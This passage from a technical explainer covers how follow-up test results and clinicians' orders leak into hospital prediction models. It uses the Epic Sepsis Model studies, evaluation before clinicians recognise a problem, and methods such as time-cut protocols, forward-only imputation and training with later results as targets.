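The effusion results follow the expected order, which is good evidence that the test responds to shortcuts of this kind. Comparing the models by AUROC alone would have been misleading. The average AUROC was higher with the stronger link (0.90) than with the original data (0.88), although the models trained with the stronger link were much less fair.

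The acne result is less clear. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut probably wasn't the main cause of the unfairness there, but the acne value of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they count as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data. The two results fall on either side of the usual significance threshold, but that is a weak reason to treat them as opposites.

A firmer finding is that a model that encodes an attribute doesn't necessarily use it. Among effusion models that predicted age with similar errors (8.5 to 9.5 years), performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data, and by 47% per decade after training on the data with the stronger link between age and effusion.

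The method could carry over to follow-up measurements if the developer tracked accuracy at the real prediction time instead of fairness. When the follow-up is an ordinary column, hiding it in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training rows is a simpler way to vary reliance than adding a second output. If accuracy without the follow-up rises steadily as the models rely on it less, reliance is probably causing the loss of accuracy.

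Brown and colleagues' second output would be more useful when the later information has no column of its own. For example, a model might infer from the morning's pattern of tests that staff were going to repeat the creatinine. The developer could add an output that predicts the repeat and vary its influence. But the morning's pattern is legitimate input for an 08:00 prediction, so it wouldn't by itself be a fault if the model strongly encoded the repeat.

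The method's limits also apply here. The correlation can detect a shortcut but doesn't measure how much harm it does, and it is unreliable if the settings barely change the encoding. Brown and colleagues also found that results varied more between models than between resampled groups of test patients, so a developer who trains only one model per setting could mistake random variation for a trend.

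### What bioLeak automates

The R package *bioLeak* can automate some of this work. It keeps all of a patient's rows on the same side of each split, or splits by hospital study, laboratory batch or time. It fits normalisation and gap-filling on the training rows only. It also checks for near-duplicate patients and for inputs that predict the outcome suspiciously well, and produces a report.

The package's most relevant function compares a "leaky" analysis with a "guarded" one. The user runs both on the same repeated splits, and the package subtracts one score from the other for each repeat. It then averages the differences, giving less weight to outlying repeats. It reports a significance test with at least five paired repeats and a confidence interval with at least ten, but recommends at least 20. If the two analyses used different splits, it reports only the difference.

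In a demonstration using gene activity from 2,015 ovarian cancer samples, the average AUROC was 0.791 for the leaky analysis and 0.611 for the guarded one. The difference was 0.180, with an interval of 0.172 to 0.186. The interval is narrow partly because all 20 repeats reused the same samples. It mainly reflects variation between splits, and the gap could change by more with new patients.

The two analyses also differed in more than leaked inputs. A separate comparison on the same samples changed one thing at a time:

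| Analysis | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded: whole studies held out, 100 selected genes | 0.610 | |
| Same, with all 2,000 genes | 0.682 | +0.072 |
| Same, with samples split at random | 0.717 | +0.035 |
| Same, with leaked inputs added | 0.810 | +0.093 |

Less than half of the 0.200-point gap came from the leaked inputs, and the share attributed to each change would differ if the changes were made in another order. A developer testing follow-up measurements should therefore keep the splits, settings and other columns the same in both analyses.

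The package is much weaker at finding a follow-up measurement that the user hasn't identified. In one of its simulations, each row contained a later value of a biological marker. With 100 patients and some real signal in the data, the general check flagged 65% of tables with this leak. It also flagged 57% of tables with no leak, because it responds to any predictive signal, legitimate or not.

The scan of individual inputs flags only those that almost determine the outcome on their own, with an AUROC of about 0.95 or more. An evening creatinine could score far below that and still add a great deal to a mortality model. Splitting by time doesn't remove it either, so the developer still has to identify the late columns before using the package to measure their contribution.

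### Choosing a design

| Question | Design |
|---|---|
| Is the model less accurate for patients who have no follow-up? | Split comparison |
| How would the existing model perform if the follow-up were missing? | Masking test, with the gap filled as in the live system |
| How much accuracy does the follow-up add beyond the legitimate inputs? | Retraining test, with all later information removed together |
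| How much accuracy has reliance on the follow-up cost? | Retrained model's score minus the masked model's score, both without the follow-up |
| Does the model use the value, or only the fact that a repeat exists? | Shuffling among similar patients who have a follow-up |
| How much can whether and when staff repeated a test predict? | Model given only presence and timing |
| Does accuracy at prediction time improve as reliance falls? | Series of models with the follow-up hidden in different shares of the training rows |

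## Testing predictions made before clinicians act

Removing every follow-up measurement doesn't show whether a model works before anyone suspects a problem. In the hypothetical list of inputs for the 08:00 model, the lactate and blood-culture orders pass any timestamp check because they were placed before 08:00. But the doctor who ordered the culture at 06:20 already suspected an infection, so a sepsis alert at 08:00 based on those orders would add nothing.

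To test whether a model warns clinicians earlier, researchers have to score the predictions it made before clinicians acted. Several teams have done this for the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use, and the results were very different for its two versions.

### Choosing a recognition proxy

Hospital records don't show when a doctor first suspected sepsis. Researchers therefore use a recognition proxy, a recorded event that they take as a sign that clinicians already suspect the condition. Yang and colleagues describe four kinds:

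| Recognition proxy | Example | Usual timing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written suspicion | "Possible sepsis" in a ward-round note | Can be early | Staff may write it late or not at all |
| Investigation | Order for a blood culture, lactate test or scan | Often before treatment | Some wards order these tests routinely |
| Treatment | Antibiotics, fluids, transfer to intensive care | Usually later | The clinician has already decided |
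| Formal record | Diagnosis code | Up to days later | Staff may enter it after the outcome is known |

The researchers choose a proxy before they see any results and find when it first occurs in each patient's record. They discard the predictions made from that moment on and score the rest, then repeat the analysis with other proxies.

Suppose a model gives a patient a score from 0 to 100 every hour, and the hospital sends an alert when the score is 6 or higher. A doctor orders a lactate test at 05:30, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 07:30.

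| Time | 04:00 | 05:00 | 06:00 | 07:00 | 08:00 | 09:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 4 | 9 | 14 | 25 | 30 |

The highest score is 30 over the whole period, 14 before the patient meets the criteria, and 4 before the lactate order. This case counts as detected in the first two analyses and missed in the third.

Yang and colleagues ask researchers to state in advance how they will handle routine orders and patients with no proxy for clinical suspicion. If an emergency department measures lactate in everyone on arrival, keeping only predictions made before the first lactate test would discard nearly all of them, even though a routine test does not indicate suspicion. The result also depends on the chosen proxy. A doctor may have been worried for an hour before ordering the test, and that worry may already have affected the model's other inputs.

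### The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, and its sepsis model uses data from those records. Version 1 is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk score. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company describes 50 inputs, including test results, vital signs and medication orders. An order for antibiotics can therefore raise the score.

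Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The university attributes the lower score to the study leaving out alerts that came after clinicians had intervened. But the hospital, the patients and the definition of sepsis also differed, so the timing of alerts may explain only part of the gap. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis in the 2021 study, an alert might have helped only the 183 (7%) who triggered one and had not received antibiotics in time.

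A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), better isolated the effect of timing by scoring the same model on the same hospital stays in three ways. It included 77,582 stays, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. Its main proxy for when clinicians recognized sepsis was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. In 84.8% of the sepsis stays, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

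Kamran and colleagues took the highest score in each stay and counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. In the table, sensitivity is the share of sepsis stays that had an alert, and positive predictive value is the share of stays with an alert in which the patient had sepsis.

| Predictions scored | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
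| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the positive predictive value is about the same as the overall sepsis rate of 4.9%, so picking patients at random would have done about as well.

The result depended on which orders served as the proxy:

| Predictions before the first order for | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fluids | 0.61 |
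| Antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| Blood culture | 0.53 |
| Blood culture or lactate | 0.49 |
| Any of the four | 0.47 |

Kamran and colleagues suggest that the blood-culture result is low because doctors order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. They also note that test orders tend to come earlier than treatment orders, which makes the prediction harder. The result for fluids is weak evidence about the model because fewer than 30% of patients with sepsis had a fluid order, and half of those orders came at least four minutes after the patient met the criteria, so this cutoff left most patients' scores unchanged.

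### Less data or fewer clues from clinicians

Cutting off the data earlier also gives the model less information. When patients met the sepsis criteria, their records contained a median of 79 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 22 at the first sign of treatment. Even a model that used no signs of clinicians' suspicion might therefore perform worse at the earlier time.

To check this, Kamran and colleagues divided the patients with sepsis into five groups by the number of orders in their records when treatment began. In all five groups, the model did worse when limited to predictions made before treatment than when limited to those made before patients met the sepsis criteria, so nearly empty records can't be the whole explanation. But the gap was smaller in groups with more orders, which suggests that the amount of data matters too.

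They also built a comparison model, the Baseline Model, from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about current orders.

| Model | AUROC before criteria | AUROC before first order | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, version 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Baseline Model | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The Baseline Model didn't use orders as inputs, yet its AUROC fell by 0.09, so most of Epic's drop could have happened without any reliance on orders. Epic's AUROC fell by 0.06 more, which is better evidence of such reliance, and Kamran and colleagues interpret it that way. This difference is only a rough estimate of the effect of relying on orders, because the two models differ in other ways and vital signs can also reflect clinicians' suspicion.

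### Why the AUROC fell below 0.5

The way the researchers cut the records is a simpler explanation for the AUROC of 0.47 than the model ranking patients slightly worse than chance.

The researchers cut each sepsis patient's record at the first order, but apparently kept the whole stay for patients without sepsis. The published percentages allow a rough check. If the researchers had also cut the other patients' stays at their first order for antibiotics or a lactate test, the number of false alarms should have fallen in the analysis of predictions made before the first order. With all predictions included, the model correctly flagged 79% of 3,766 sepsis stays, or about 2,975. If these were 16% of all stays with an alert, about 15,600 stays had a false alarm. The same calculation gives about 16,500 for predictions made before the sepsis criteria were met and 14,300 for those made before the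 first order. Because the percentages are rounded, the true number could be the same in all three analyses.

A maximum tends to be higher when it is taken over more scores. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, whereas the median stay for patients without sepsis was 86 hours. The model produces three scores an hour, so a sepsis patient with 4 hours before the first order has 12 scores, and a typical patient without sepsis has 258.

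Suppose all these scores were independent random numbers. Each of the 270 would be equally likely to be the highest, so the sepsis patient, who has 12 of them, would have the highest score with a probability of 12/270, or 0.04. An AUROC calculated from such pairs would be 0.04, although the scores contain no information. Real scores change slowly, so the effect is much weaker, but a useless model would still have an AUROC below 0.5, and a value of 0.47 might reflect a little real signal.

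Unequal windows may also account for part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because the last cut shortened only the sepsis patients' records. They could help explain the smaller gap among patients with more orders, who had probably been in hospital longer and had more scores. The effect reverses when all predictions are included. Patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours, so their highest score came from about three times as many scores as for patients without sepsis, which probably inflated the 0.87.

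A fairer comparison uses the same time window for both groups. If a patient's first order came 4 hours after admission, the researchers could compare that patient's highest score so far with the highest scores so far of patients who were also 4 hours into their stay and had no such order yet.

The low positive predictive value is harder to dismiss because a false alarm takes up staff time however long the patient stays. The model also detected only one in five sepsis cases before the first order.

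Epic raised a different objection. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that hospitals with other workflows had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. The 44% figure comes from a before-and-after study that identified patients by billing codes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, consider the study open to bias because greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not speed up antibiotics.

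### What changed in version 2

Epic released version 2 in 2022. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1. At least four things changed:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Logistic regression | Many small decision trees added together |
| Sepsis in the training data | Billing codes, with onset at the clinician's intervention | Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition |
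| Antibiotic orders | An input | Less reliance on them |
| Training data | Three healthcare organisations | Can also learn from the hospital's own records |

According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic's revised sepsis model relies less on antibiotic orders. But its inputs still include clinicians' actions, such as medication administration and procedures, according to Dutta and colleagues.

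*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, including emergency visits that didn't lead to admission. The study's proxy for clinicians recognizing sepsis was the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test, or a culture of blood or another body fluid.

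| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before first order | Positive predictive value | Median scores per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 93 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 83 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 16 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 11 |

The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. The positive predictive values are for alerts raised before patients met the sepsis criteria, with each system's threshold set to catch 60% of cases. At Michigan, a value of 0.13 means nearly seven false alarms for every correct alert.

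The 60% figure also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't back yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no result. At Michigan this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

Wong and colleagues also ran version 1 in the background on the same patients. For predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 did better at every site, both on these predictions and on those made before the first order. But only version 2 had been trained on each health system's own records and tested on the definition of sepsis it had learned. The study therefore can't separate the effect of removing clues about clinicians' suspicion from the effects of the new method,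 the new definition and local training. Comparing Kamran's 0.47 with Wong's 0.80 at Michigan is even less informative, because the patients and the definition of sepsis also changed.

### Why the small drop is hard to interpret

Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff suspected an infection, which Wong and colleagues identified from a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. Clinicians therefore eventually treated every case in the study for infection. If everyone missed a patient's sepsis, the study counted the patient as not having it and a correct alert as a false alarm. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that removing orders from a model's inputs doesn't remove clinicians' judgement if the outcome is partly defined by orders.

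The overlap can also make the test before recognition too easy to pass. Dutta and colleagues applied Kamran's method to version 2 on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system. They dated Sepsis-3 from the qualifying culture or antibiotics, so their ordinary analysis already stopped at about the time of those orders. As expected, cutting off predictions at the orders did not change the AUROC for Sepsis-3. The same cutoff slightly lowered the AUROC under a definition based on vital signs and organ function instead.

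Lactate is a more informative proxy here because it isn't part of that starting point. When only predictions made before the first lactate order were counted, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance before recognition did not significantly degrade, which doesn't fit this result.

The fall to 0.75 may not reflect reliance on lactate orders either. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This measure summarises how many flagged patients have sepsis as the alert threshold varies, and its chance level equals the share of all patients with sepsis. It most likely rose because this share increased, as it would if the analysis kept only patients who had a lactate order. Those patients were probably sicker and more alike, and so harder to rank. Wong and colleagues, who kept patients without an order, found a drop of at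 most 0.02 with lactate as the proxy.

Alerts can affect the proxy as well. In Wong's study, clinicians saw version 2's alerts, so an alert at 10:00 could have prompted a blood culture at 10:20. The analysis would count this as a prediction made 20 minutes before recognition, even if the alert was the only reason for the order. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts could have inflated the model's accuracy, but they found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2. At Mass General Brigham, clinicians didn't see the model's scores, so the scores couldn't have influenced their orders.

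### One score per stay or every score

Taking the highest score per stay also affects the results for version 2. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues measured this effect, without training the model locally, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

The researchers first took each patient's highest score in the 8 hours before sepsis, or in the whole stay for patients without sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.86. Then, at each hour after admission, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The average AUROC was only 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every correct one. When each alert blocked further alerts for eight hours, as some hospitals arrange, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

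Using the highest score probably raised the AUROC at Tufts but probably lowered it in Kamran's test before the first order. The difference comes from the patients without sepsis. Kamran and colleagues studied inpatients, whose median stay was 86 hours. The Tufts data included emergency visits, and the median stay for patients without sepsis was 4.7 hours, so most of them had fewer scores than a sepsis patient with a full 8-hour window.

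Among the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the AUROC was highest at the sites with the fewest scores per patient, and the same effect may be part of the reason. It can't be the only reason, because the AUROC still ranged from 0.75 at Michigan to 0.85 at MetroHealth when they judged every prediction by whether sepsis began within the next 12 hours. They suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have on arrival than those that develop in hospital.

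The comparison with clinicians' recognition of sepsis used only the highest score per encounter, so Wong's 0.80 to 0.90 doesn't show how well an individual score predicts sepsis before anyone has acted.

### What a gap can and can't be attributed to

Cutting records at a proxy may remove some patients, leaves the rest with fewer scores, and moves the predictions further from the event. In Kamran's data, a quarter of the antibiotic orders came more than 11 hours before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and predicting sepsis 11 hours ahead is harder than predicting it 30 minutes ahead. Some of those antibiotics may have been for another infection, in which case the cut came before anyone suspected sepsis.

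Yang and colleagues warn that the difference between scores before and after a cut doesn't measure how much clinicians' judgement contributed. They advise using comparable patients and time horizons where possible, and reporting the score at the intended stage of care as a separate result.

A single ablation test, which removes an input by masking it or retraining the model without it, cannot separate the role of the doctor's judgement from that of the patient's condition. Removing the lactate column, for example, takes away both the doctor's decision to order the test and the result, which contains real information about the patient. The drop in performance could therefore overstate the role of judgement. It could also understate it, because other columns still contain signs of the doctor's suspicion. Separating the two requires knowing why staff took each measurement and making a comparison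 designed for that purpose.

### Testing whether a model recognises a change

Yang and colleagues want hospitals to answer two questions before they deploy a model. Is the information its performance depends on available when staff most need help? And has anyone shown that the model still performs well when that information changes, for example at another hospital or before doctors order tests?

A model that predicts a future event can be tested on its intended patients using only predictions made before clinicians act, with a suitable proxy marking that time. This provides much of the evidence needed to judge whether follow-up measurements inflate the model's apparent accuracy. Yang and colleagues propose three tests for the stronger claim that a model recognises a change in the patient's condition before clinicians do.

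The first establishes when the change became recognisable, without relying on what clinicians did. Reviewers look at the record as it stood at successive times and judge at each one whether the patient has departed from the expected course. In Yang and colleagues' example, reviewers assess a patient three days after pancreatic surgery, using only the observations, drain output and test results available by 06:00. They don't know the model's scores or what happened next, and the sample includes patients with and without later complications.

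The second test compares the model's output with the reviewers' judgements. It measures how well the model separates patients who have departed from the expected course from those who haven't, whether its stated probabilities are accurate, and how many false alerts it produces per patient over a given period. A patient who gets worse and then recovers without treatment still counts as having departed from the expected course.

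The third test compares the time of the alert with the reviewers' judgements and the recognition proxy. In an invented case, the reviewers see no departure at 06:00 but see one at 10:00, and a doctor orders a blood culture at 15:00.

| Time of alert | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 05:00 | A prediction, made before the change was recognisable |
| 08:00 | Unclear, because the change became recognisable some time between 06:00 and 10:00 |
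| 12:00 | Recognition of the change, three hours before the proxy |
| 16:00 | After clinicians had acted |

The model should run silently during these tests, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, so that they can't prompt the orders used as proxies. Yang and colleagues present the framework without testing it on patient data, so how much expert time it needs is still unknown. To limit the work, they suggest having a second reviewer reassess only a sample of the records, chosen in advance and not restricted to disagreements or alerts.

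## Building a model that works without the follow-up result

The most direct fix is to delete the follow-up columns and train the model again, as in the retraining test. This can be enough when later information appears only in columns the developer can identify. But later results may have entered summaries, clinical notes or values filled in for missing data, and deleting the columns also discards data that could help during training. Other remedies address these problems, with different drawbacks and different amounts of supporting evidence.

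### Cutting the records before combining them

A time filter can fail if the developer applies it after calculating summary values. Suppose a developer calculates stay A's mean creatinine for the whole day, attaches it to the 06:00 sample, and then deletes every row timed after 08:00. The 06:00 row remains, and its mean of 1.65 still includes the evening result.

Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, set out a protocol that fixes the order of the steps. For each prediction time, the developer first cuts every source table at that time, and only then joins the tables and calculates summaries. The program also finds the latest record it has read for each group of inputs:

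$$T = \max(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_k)$$

Here $t_1$ to $t_k$ are the times of the records used for that group. If $T$ is later than the prediction time, the program stops. In the 08:00 model, a mean based only on the morning creatinine has a $T$ of 07:15, when the laboratory system stored the result, so it passes. The whole-day mean has a $T$ of 19:10, so the program stops.

The researchers tested the protocol on online university courses, predicting which of 32,593 enrolments would end in a pass. After seven days of a course, their best model had an AUROC of 0.715. When they deliberately included records from after day seven, the same type of model reached 0.967, and later assignments and grades alone were enough to reach 0.962. Without later records, the best AUROC after eight weeks was only 0.860, so the leak made a one-week prediction look more accurate than an eight-week prediction without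 it.

The check also works for hospital data, though the size of that effect may not carry over. Its main weakness is that it depends on correct times. The course data record when students submitted their work but not when they received their grades, so Lê and colleagues assumed that each grade was visible immediately. A hospital developer who calculated $T$ from draw times would likewise be assuming that blood test results were available as soon as the blood was drawn. The developer also has to rebuild the table for every prediction time. Finally, the check does nothing about the blood culture that a worried doctor ordered at 06:20.

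### Filling gaps from the past only

A model that runs live can fill gaps only with information from before the prediction. The simplest method is to carry the last result forward, so stay A's creatinine at noon is still entered as 1.4.

Many imputation methods also use later values. A well-known example is *BRITS* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2018), which uses recurrent neural networks. Such a network processes a patient's measurements in order and keeps a running summary, from which it estimates the next values. If a value is missing, the network substitutes its own estimate. The summary fades as the time since the last measurement grows. BRITS processes the record forwards and backwards, then averages the two estimates. During training, a penalty for disagreement pulls the estimates closer together.

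Cao and colleagues also tested a version that reads the data only forwards in time. Their data covered the first 48 hours of 4,000 intensive care stays, with up to 78% of the values missing.

| | Forwards only | Both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error on hidden values (standardised) | 0.300 | 0.281 |
| AUROC for death in hospital | 0.840 | 0.850 |

Removing the backward pass raised the error by about 7% and lowered the AUROC by 0.01, a small drop in performance for a model that can run live. The drop might be larger when a whole panel is missing, because the researchers hid individual values at random and both versions could often use other results from the same time.

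Simple methods can also do well. *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of filling gaps without using later hours. The researchers trained the same type of XGBoost model on each version of the records from 40,336 intensive care patients. Carrying results forward gave an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.744 for leaving the gaps to XGBoost, 0.733 for filling in the mean and 0.732 for BRITS. The comparison was unfair to BRITS because the researchers ran it on each hour separately, so it couldn't use the patient's earlier hours. Carrying results forward probably did best because it added those earlier results to each row.

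The choice of filling method also changed which patients would trigger an alert. When each model flagged the 10% of patients it placed at highest risk, the model using carried-forward results shared only about six in ten of its flagged patients with any model using another method. Those other models shared 67% to 86% with each other, although most of their AUROCs did not differ significantly. A developer who changes the filling method to remove a leak should therefore check which patients the model flags as well as its AUROC.

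Carried-forward results can be old. In Siddappa and colleagues' data, the median gap between laboratory measurements was 5 hours, but the longest was 326 hours, nearly two weeks. Adding the age of each result as an input lets the model give older results less weight. The age also carries information about how often staff test the patient, which may reflect what they suspect.

### When reading in both directions is sound

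A model can legitimately use later values if it predicts only after the whole observation window has ended. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*, used this approach for 3,905 patients with ovarian cancer or multiple myeloma (a bone marrow cancer). Their model used 10 to 30 days of blood tests to estimate the risk of 162 diagnoses over the following two years. It processed each window in both directions, so a result from day 20 could affect the weight of one from day 3, but both were already in the record when the model made its prediction.

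For each diagnosis, the researchers also excluded from the evaluation any window that ended after the diagnosis had entered the patient's record. The AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 across eight groups of outcomes.

This reasoning holds only if every result in the window is available when the model runs. If a laboratory is still processing a sample from the last afternoon, that result belongs in the next window. The end of the window also can't depend on the outcome, as it did for patients C and D, whose records ended at sepsis and discharge. BRITS meets these conditions if a hospital uses it at hour 48 to predict later deaths. At hour 12, the hospital could run it in both directions, but only over the first 12 hours.

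### Hiding follow-ups during training

Some models have to work both with and without a follow-up result, for example on the morning round and again in the evening. The developer can prepare a model for this by hiding the result in a random share of the training rows.

The earlier worked example shows the trade-off. A linear model estimates the morning creatinine as $ax + bz$, where $x$ summarises the other morning tests and $z$ is the evening creatinine. If training replaces $z$ with its mean in a share $h$ of the rows, the equations for the best weights become:

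$$a + 0.5(1-h)b = 0.6$$

$$0.5a + b = 0.8$$

As $h$ rises, the model gives more weight to the other morning tests:

| Share of training rows with the evening value hidden | R² with the evening value | R² without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 75% | 0.64 | 0.36 |

A model trained entirely without the evening value scores 0.36, so hiding the value in half of the rows removes most of the avoidable loss with little downside. The linear model has to use the same weights whether or not the value is present, but a neural network can learn a different rule for each case and might lose less. If the follow-up result will never be available when the model is used, the developer can remove it entirely.

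There is little direct evidence on what share of recorded values is best to hide during training. Xiang and colleagues trained AID-MAE with between 12.5% and 75% of them hidden, and its AUROC for death in intensive care stayed between 0.873 and 0.877. Hiding rarely measured tests more or less often than common ones also made little difference. But these experiments used each patient's ordinary first-day data, so they don't show which share best prepares a model to work without follow-up results.

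Fani and colleagues hid values more often for tests with a high coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The most variable quarter of tests received a weight of 0.8 and the rest 0.2, with 25% of values hidden overall. If all tests were equally common, this would hide about 57% of the values for the variable tests and 14% for the others. The AUROC for predicting death in hospital was 0.691, compared with 0.657 when values were hidden at the same rate for all tests.

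That is a gain in general accuracy, not in robustness to missing follow-ups. The coefficient of variation combines differences between patients with changes within each patient. Creatinine can vary widely between patients but change slowly within each one, which is when a follow-up reveals the most. The method also leaves the time of each test visible to the model, so it is unsuitable for predictions made before anyone orders the repeat test.

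How results are hidden during training also matters, because staff usually order tests in panels. On each training pass, Lübberstedt and colleagues hid each result from their gap-filling model with a probability of 0.2 and each whole day of results with a probability of 0.05. The first rule alone would almost never hide a whole day's panel.

Even hiding a whole day of data leaves later days visible. *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (2026) treats imputation and forecasting as different tasks. For imputation, it hides one value of each of 13 laboratory tests. For forecasting, it hides every laboratory result after a cutoff. The forecasting setup matches how a model runs on the ward, provided the developer also removes later vital signs, drugs and notes.

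### Separate models

Another option is to train one model for patients with a repeat test and another for patients without. But at 08:00, no patient has had the evening repeat and nobody knows who will, so it is unclear which model to use for each patient.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 past patients had no repeat measurement and 5% of them died, while the other 400 did have one and 20% of them died. The overall death rate is 11%. A model trained only on the 600 would predict an average risk of about 5% for similar patients. If the hospital used this model for everyone at 08:00, the model would underestimate the overall risk unless the morning's data fully accounted for the difference between the groups.

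The developer should instead divide the task by what is known when the model runs. The 08:00 model trains on all 1,000 patients, with every follow-up result removed. At 20:00, staff know which patients have a follow-up result, so the hospital can use one model for them and another for the rest. Each trains on past patients who were in the same group at 20:00.

Lê and colleagues trained a separate model for each weekly cutoff. At day 7, the most important input was the number of clicks on course pages, while at day 56 it was the average grade. The best type of model also changed after the second week. This suggests that different prediction times may need different models, but the researchers didn't compare them with a single model for all weeks. No study discussed here tests separate models for patients with and without a repeat.

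Using separate models also leaves each one with less data, and a patient's risk score can jump just because a new result moves them from one model to another. The approach becomes impractical with many tests, since ten tests that may or may not have been repeated give 1,024 possible combinations. At 20:00, the choice of model also depends on whether staff repeated the test, which they may have done because they were worried about the patient.

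### Using later results as training targets

A follow-up result can help train a model without ever being an input. The model receives only what is available at prediction time, and training asks it to predict both the outcome and the later result. In simplified form, the training error is:

$$L = L_{\text{outcome}} + w L_{\text{later results}}$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the later results count in training. The model makes both predictions from the same internal features, so training favours features that also predict the patient's later blood tests. Once the model is in use, the hospital ignores its blood test predictions. This is one form of learning with privileged information, which means training with data that won't be available when the model is used.

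Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell (1996), in *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present*, tested the idea on 14,199 hospital patients with pneumonia, 10.9% of whom died. They wanted to identify low-risk patients who might not need admission. Their neural network used 30 measurements usually available before admission, such as age and pulse, to predict risk and, as extra targets, laboratory results from the hospital stay. They trained it on small random samples of patients, to imitate fields with less data, and tested it on about 12,000 others.

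The researchers combined the extra targets with a second technique, which trains the network to rank patients by risk rather than to predict death directly. The table shows how many patients died among those whom each network put in its lowest-risk group:

| Size of the lowest-risk group | Deaths, standard network | Deaths, both techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of patients | 1.40% | 0.74% |
| 20% | 1.90% | 1.27% |
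| 30% | 2.52% | 1.97% |
| 40% | 3.40% | 2.69% |
| 50% | 4.21% | 3.64% |

Deaths fell by between 13.5% and 47.1%, but much of that reduction came from the ranking technique. Adding the extra targets to the technique lowered the error for every group size, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the three largest groups.

Caruana and colleagues also tested a method that first predicts the later laboratory results and then uses those predictions as inputs, but it didn't bring comparable benefits. A follow-up result estimated from the morning's data contains no new information about the patient, whereas a real one used as a training target does.

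Caruana and de Sa later showed that some features are more useful as outputs than as inputs, even though the model uses an output feature only during training. More recently, Uddin and colleagues used length of stay as an extra training target for their intensive care model. This is legitimate, but they also included length of stay among the inputs, which caused the leak they later found.

The pneumonia experiment is 30 years old, and extra targets may help less when a developer has data from hundreds of thousands of hospital stays. All of its patients were in hospital, so their death rates don't show how they would have fared at home. Patients who had no repeat test also have no follow-up result to use as a target. The developer can leave these missing results out of the training error, but the model then learns about later results only from patients whom staff chose to test again.

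### Screening clinical notes

Clinical notes can reveal the outcome even when their timestamps are correct. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) studied 1,956 planned spine operations. The next day, 438 patients went home. The researchers trained a language model to predict next-day discharge from the notes, then found the most influential words using SHAP, a method that assigns each input a share of the prediction. They blanked out influential words in the training notes if those words were also on a list of terms such as "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow", then retrained the model. They left the test notes unchanged.

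| | Original notes | Screened notes |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Share of next-day discharges found | 68% | 57% |
| Share of flagged patients who went home | 61% | 66% |
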